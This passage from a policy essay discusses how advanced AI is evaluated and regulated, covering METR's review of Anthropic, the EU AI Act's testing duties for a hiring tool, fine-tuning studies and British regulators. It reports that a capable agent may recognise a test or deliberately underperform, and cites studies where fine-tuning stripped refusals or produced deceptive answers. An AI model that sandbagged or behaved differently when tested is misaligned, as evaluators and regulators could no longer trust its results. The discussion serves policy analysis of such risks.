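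METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

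An assurance that a model is safe because it cannot do something no longer holds once a later model can. If METR had agreed because the training had worked, the conclusion might have carried over to somewhat stronger models. A deployer that reads only the word "low" would not learn that the reason for it may not hold for the next release. The review also depended on access that no hospital or bank could expect to get.

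### The case against treating AI as a product

Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues against evaluating advanced AI the way cars, drugs and industrial valves are evaluated, by testing the finished product and then deciding whether to release it. One reason is that nobody can yet establish how an AI system will behave in use by examining it beforehand. The other is that a sufficiently capable system can do harm while its makers are still developing or testing it, whereas a car with a faulty brake line endangers the public only once it is on the road.

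When Korzekwa wrote this in early 2023, the evidence for the second reason was mostly old experiments and games. The British incident has made that evidence much stronger. The harm the institute narrowly avoided would have come from the test itself, and no check before release could have prevented it. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* raises a different problem, arguing that auditors of AI systems check many known faults but have no agreed standard to compare them with, so their results cannot establish that a system is safe for a particular job.

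Part of the answer is that product safety is broader than Korzekwa describes. Drug regulators control trials as well as sales, and the general standard for safety electronics applies from the first concept onwards. A safety engineer would treat testing a capable agent as hazardous in itself and contain the test accordingly, which is what the British institute now says it does. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* also leaves room for a second kind of safety work. It makes the developer of a general model responsible for checking whether the model could evade human control, separately from the engineers who build it into a car. Korzekwa accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others.

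Korzekwa's first reason is harder to answer. Drugs and valves behave the same whether or not they are being tested. The comparison with drugs still works well for an AI note-taker's errors, because the model has no tendency to hide them. But when a capable agent is tested for deliberate misbehaviour, good results could mean either that it is safe or that it recognised the test.

To avoid trusting tests too far while still using them, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind each safety claim and have outside experts review them. One assumption is that the testers have thought of every way the model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails a simplified version of a dangerous task would also fail the real one. A third is that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which they may not have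 done if it deliberately performed badly.

These assumptions are easier to defend when the danger comes from people. The testers then need to be at least as resourceful as the attackers, and specialists such as the NNSA's staff can help. When the danger comes from the model acting on its own, the testers have to anticipate methods that no human would think of, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to show that testers have done so. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development wherever the assumptions lack adequate support. Under that rule, Anthropic could have defended its July models by arguing that they were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But after METR's review, it would have struggled to persuade outside experts that its tests showed the models were well aligned.

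## The EU AI Act's division of testing duties

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some testing compulsory, but it does not go as far as Barnett and Thiergart, who would make developers defend their safety claims before outside experts. The Act divides the work among companies that train models, companies that build applications and organisations that use them, which it calls *deployers*. Most of the testing duties fall on *providers*, the companies that put a model or an application on the market under their own name, rather than on deployers.

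### Who must test what

Most of the testing that the Act requires applies to two groups of AI. One is general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The other group is *high-risk* applications. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The rest have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including hiring, education and law enforcement.

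| Who | Main duties | Articles | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of any general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess systemic risks | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Maker of a high-risk application | Manage risks, check data, and ensure accuracy, robustness and security | 9, 10, 15 | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
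| Deployer of a high-risk application | Oversee and monitor its use; in some cases, assess its effects on people's rights | 26, 27 | The same dates |

The developer of an ordinary general-purpose model must describe it but does not have to run safety tests. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists a copyright policy and a summary of the training content among the developer's other duties. For models with systemic risk, the developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

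In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Its safety chapter names four systemic risks that developers must examine: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Developers may rely on the code to show compliance if the Commission judges it adequate. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance.

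The same amendments postponed the duties for high-risk applications. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the duties. Applications already on sale when the duties start are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The developers' duties were not postponed. They have applied since August 2025, with special rules for older models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Act therefore does not yet show whether dividing the work this way makes applications safer.

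The Act also does not require tests for many uses. A coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk group even if it could delete a customer's database. A hospital's note-taking software would probably be high-risk only if the law treated it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

### A hiring tool built on a bought model

Suppose a software company pays for access to a general-purpose model and builds a tool to screen job applicants. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, and the model returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. A retailer buys the tool to fill entry-level jobs in its shops. Schnurr (2026) uses two similar examples in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* to show who has which duties.

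The model's developer did not train it for hiring. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must test whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks, but those tests do not measure whether the hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The developer must also tell the software company what the model can and cannot do.

The software company has the most work. Ranking job applicants is on the Annex III list, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk application even if it never alters the model. It has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and check the data it uses for training or testing. It must document the tool's accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people. The tool must also keep logs (Article 12).

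The company then carries out a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the tool meets the requirements (Article 43). It can do this itself, because biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Annex III list that may need an outside assessor. After the sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73).

The retailer may rely on the assessment as long as it uses the tool for the purpose the assessment covers. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and watch for problems, but it does not have to test the tool on its own applicants. The duty to assess effects on people's rights applies mainly to public bodies and companies that provide public services, so a city council that bought the same tool would have to do this assessment, but the retailer would not.

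Suppose the retailer starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks this would probably count as a *substantial modification*, because the original assessment covered none of it. If so, the retailer becomes the provider of the altered tool and needs a new conformity assessment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk application or gives an ordinary application a high-risk purpose also becomes a provider.

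Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications or lower the score needed to make the shortlist. The software company might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, but the need for a new assessment depends largely on whether the first one anticipated the change. The software company therefore has a reason to write its first assessment as broadly as it can.

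The testing duties may not cover some uses of AI in hiring at all. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a general chatbot, which personnel staff use to summarise CVs and compare candidates. The staff still do the ranking themselves, and it is unclear whether the company has become a provider. If it has not, nobody has to test how well the chatbot summarises CVs.

### What suppliers must hand over

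The software company cannot find out everything it needs by testing the finished tool. For example, it may discover that the tool misjudges foreign qualifications but not know whether the fault lies in the model or in the company's own instructions. Article 25(4) therefore requires the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply.

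Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that a supplier could report which risks it had found and tested for, how performance varies between settings, what might make it worse, and when an update is coming. Some of this information would go on a public website, and some would stay confidential between the supplier and the company it supplies. The most sensitive details could go to a regulator or a trusted third party. The list resembles the assumptions that come with a safety element out of context in a car, except that the Act does not specify exactly what the list must include.

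The 2026 amendments strengthened these duties. Article 25(4) now names AI models, and companies that break the rules on cooperation can be fined. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed on both changes in March. When a customer turns an ordinary application into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, known limitations and ways of failing, and access for testing.

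But the provider can avoid that last duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its application into a high-risk one. Schnurr would also let suppliers of models and other parts rule out high-risk uses, unless they knew about the use and accepted it. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, rules for hiring tools could spread to search engines and other services whose owners do not know that an AI agent is using them. The worry is reasonable, but the proposal would also let a large developer forbid use for hiring in its terms of service and leave a small customer who ignores those terms with no information. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), the think tank that published both papers, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in narrow duties. CERRE says these members bear no responsibility for the contents.

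Long supply chains also make agreements difficult, because the software company cannot sign one with a supplier it does not know about. It might buy its model through a cloud service, and an agent might combine several models and use websites chosen while it runs. Schnurr recommends that each company deal only with its direct suppliers, which would collect what they need from their own suppliers. This is more practical than a separate agreement with everyone, but any company in the chain could fail to pass on a warning.

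### When the tested model is not the one in use

Even complete test results may describe a different model from the one that ranks the CVs. Companies often *fine-tune* a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), based on a review of the research and interviews with 16 experts, warns that this can change a model unpredictably and override its safety features.

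Experiments support the warning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened its refusals, though less. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, whereas the original model gave none.

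The experiments give the software company good reason to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning rather than assume that the developer's results still hold. They do not show how much its own fine-tuning would weaken a current model, because the models tested are now old and few companies would train a hiring tool on deliberately harmful examples.

A model can also change without the customer doing anything. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 review, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. It looked for the exact version that was safety-tested, a label showing customers which version is answering them, and an account of which changes lead to new tests. None of the 13 published enough to link a tested model all the way to the one in use.

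The review also included four small tests of models in service. Behaviour differed between hosts of the same model, DeepSeek V3, and between languages within one service. It also varied over time in a test that repeated its questions over 30 days. Outsiders could not tell whether the cause was the model, a filter or the way the host ran the model. The review covered only public documents, so some providers may give paying customers a fuller record. The software company could ask for one in its written agreement, along with notice before any change.

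### Who becomes the developer after a change

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also take on the developer's duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

Fine-tuning rarely comes close. Suppose that the original model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The software company would need more than 10²⁵ operations to become its developer. If it fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) from old job applications, the usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

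6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

That is less than one part in 160,000 of the amount required. Yet the ten examples that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals took far less computing than this, so the test for who becomes a developer is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. The company has to assess the finished hiring tool anyway, so this matters more for a customer service chatbot, which is not usually high-risk. A company could weaken the chatbot's refusals by fine-tuning the model, and the Act might not require anyone to test it again.

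The threshold of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk has a similar weakness. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that some models achieve leading results with much less computing power. Someone can run a misinformation campaign with a small model, while a harmless climate model may need a lot of computing power. A fixed technical limit may also encourage companies to design around it. For example, European rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, and seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations.

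The threshold is somewhat useful because a regulator can check it before a model is released. It is only a presumption, so the Commission can add smaller models to the group and a developer can argue that a larger one should be excluded. Wang and colleagues accept technical limits as a last resort if three conditions hold: rules about uses would not work, the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Help with building weapons could meet those conditions, but unfair hiring would not, because regulators can examine hiring tools directly.

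### Why task-specific systems are easier to test

Wang and colleagues think lawmakers often write one set of rules for two very different kinds of AI. A developer trains a task-specific system, such as one that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, on past cases with known outcomes, and can hold back some of those cases to test the system's predictions. The test has a clear target and scope because the loan system has one job and will receive only loan applications. It is also reproducible, since another evaluator using the same cases and measures should get the same result.

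A general-purpose model offers none of these advantages. Its developer trained it to predict missing words, which is not what people will use it for. Evaluators have to rely on general benchmarks, which are often poor predictors of how well the model will do a job such as ranking CVs. Wang and colleagues therefore want most rules to apply to uses and their consequences rather than to models.

The hiring tool falls in between. Its inputs are always job descriptions and CVs, so a tester can define the scope much as for a loan system. Testers can also change the name on a CV and see whether the ranking moves, as Singapore's outside testers did with a job-matching service. The correct ranking is less clear, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, and an employer's past choices may have been unfair. But some task-specific systems have the same problem, since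 a lender does not learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid. How testable a system is therefore depends partly on how narrowly its maker restricts it, whatever kind of model it uses.

### Leaving systemic risks to others

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University proposes that deployers assess the risks of their own uses but not systemic risks. The retailer would have to check whether the tool treats its applicants fairly, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. This division is close to the Act's own. The proposal also fits the evidence from frontier models, where useful tests needed secret knowledge or access that no retailer has.

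However, the essay calls for outside experts and shared infrastructure to help deployers with even this work, because small businesses and local governments may lack both the staff and the money. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that even professional evaluators struggle to get access to models and data. The Act shifts most testing from the retailer to the software company, but the software company may be small too. The amendments let smaller companies submit simpler paperwork, but their applications must still meet the same standard.

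Dividing the work also lets each party assume that another has tested the part that matters. According to the essay, when every company reduces the hazards in its own component, nobody may check whether the whole system does less harm. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses four AI applications from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation will be. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm about a patient on the ward. The fourth helps allocate beds, based partly on the third's results.

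Now the first vendor retrains its software on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such updates in the original assessment, so this is not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, and the ward alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Under Article 72, vendors must consider, where relevant, how their applications interact with other AI. But the alarm's vendor may not know about the update, and the hospital may believe that four approved products are safe together.

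CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) suggests giving one company the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicate checks. Responsibility would then be shared more widely after the sale, which would help only if the hospital learned of the update in time. Only the hospital can see all four applications, so it is the obvious party to test them together, but it would need the vendors' help.

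### Britain's sector regulators

Britain has relied more on its existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked regulators in fields such as medicines, finance and workplace safety to apply five common principles to AI, instead of proposing a single AI law. A hiring tool would come mainly under equality and data protection law. The data protection regulator audited several makers of AI recruitment tools, with their consent, and made almost 300 recommendations in November 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The EU's self-assessment for hiring tools does not guarantee this kind of outside scrutiny.

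The British approach works less well for a model used in thousands of applications, because no sector regulator is responsible for it. The AI Security Institute tests some of these models, but it has depended on developers' cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators to have tests designed for their own fields, and the power to examine models and block unsafe ones.

The EU has moved a little closer to Britain's approach. The 2026 amendments exempt AI in machinery from most of the Act and require the Commission to add equivalent safety requirements to machinery law by August 2028. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can also limit duties under the Act where existing product law protects people at least as well.
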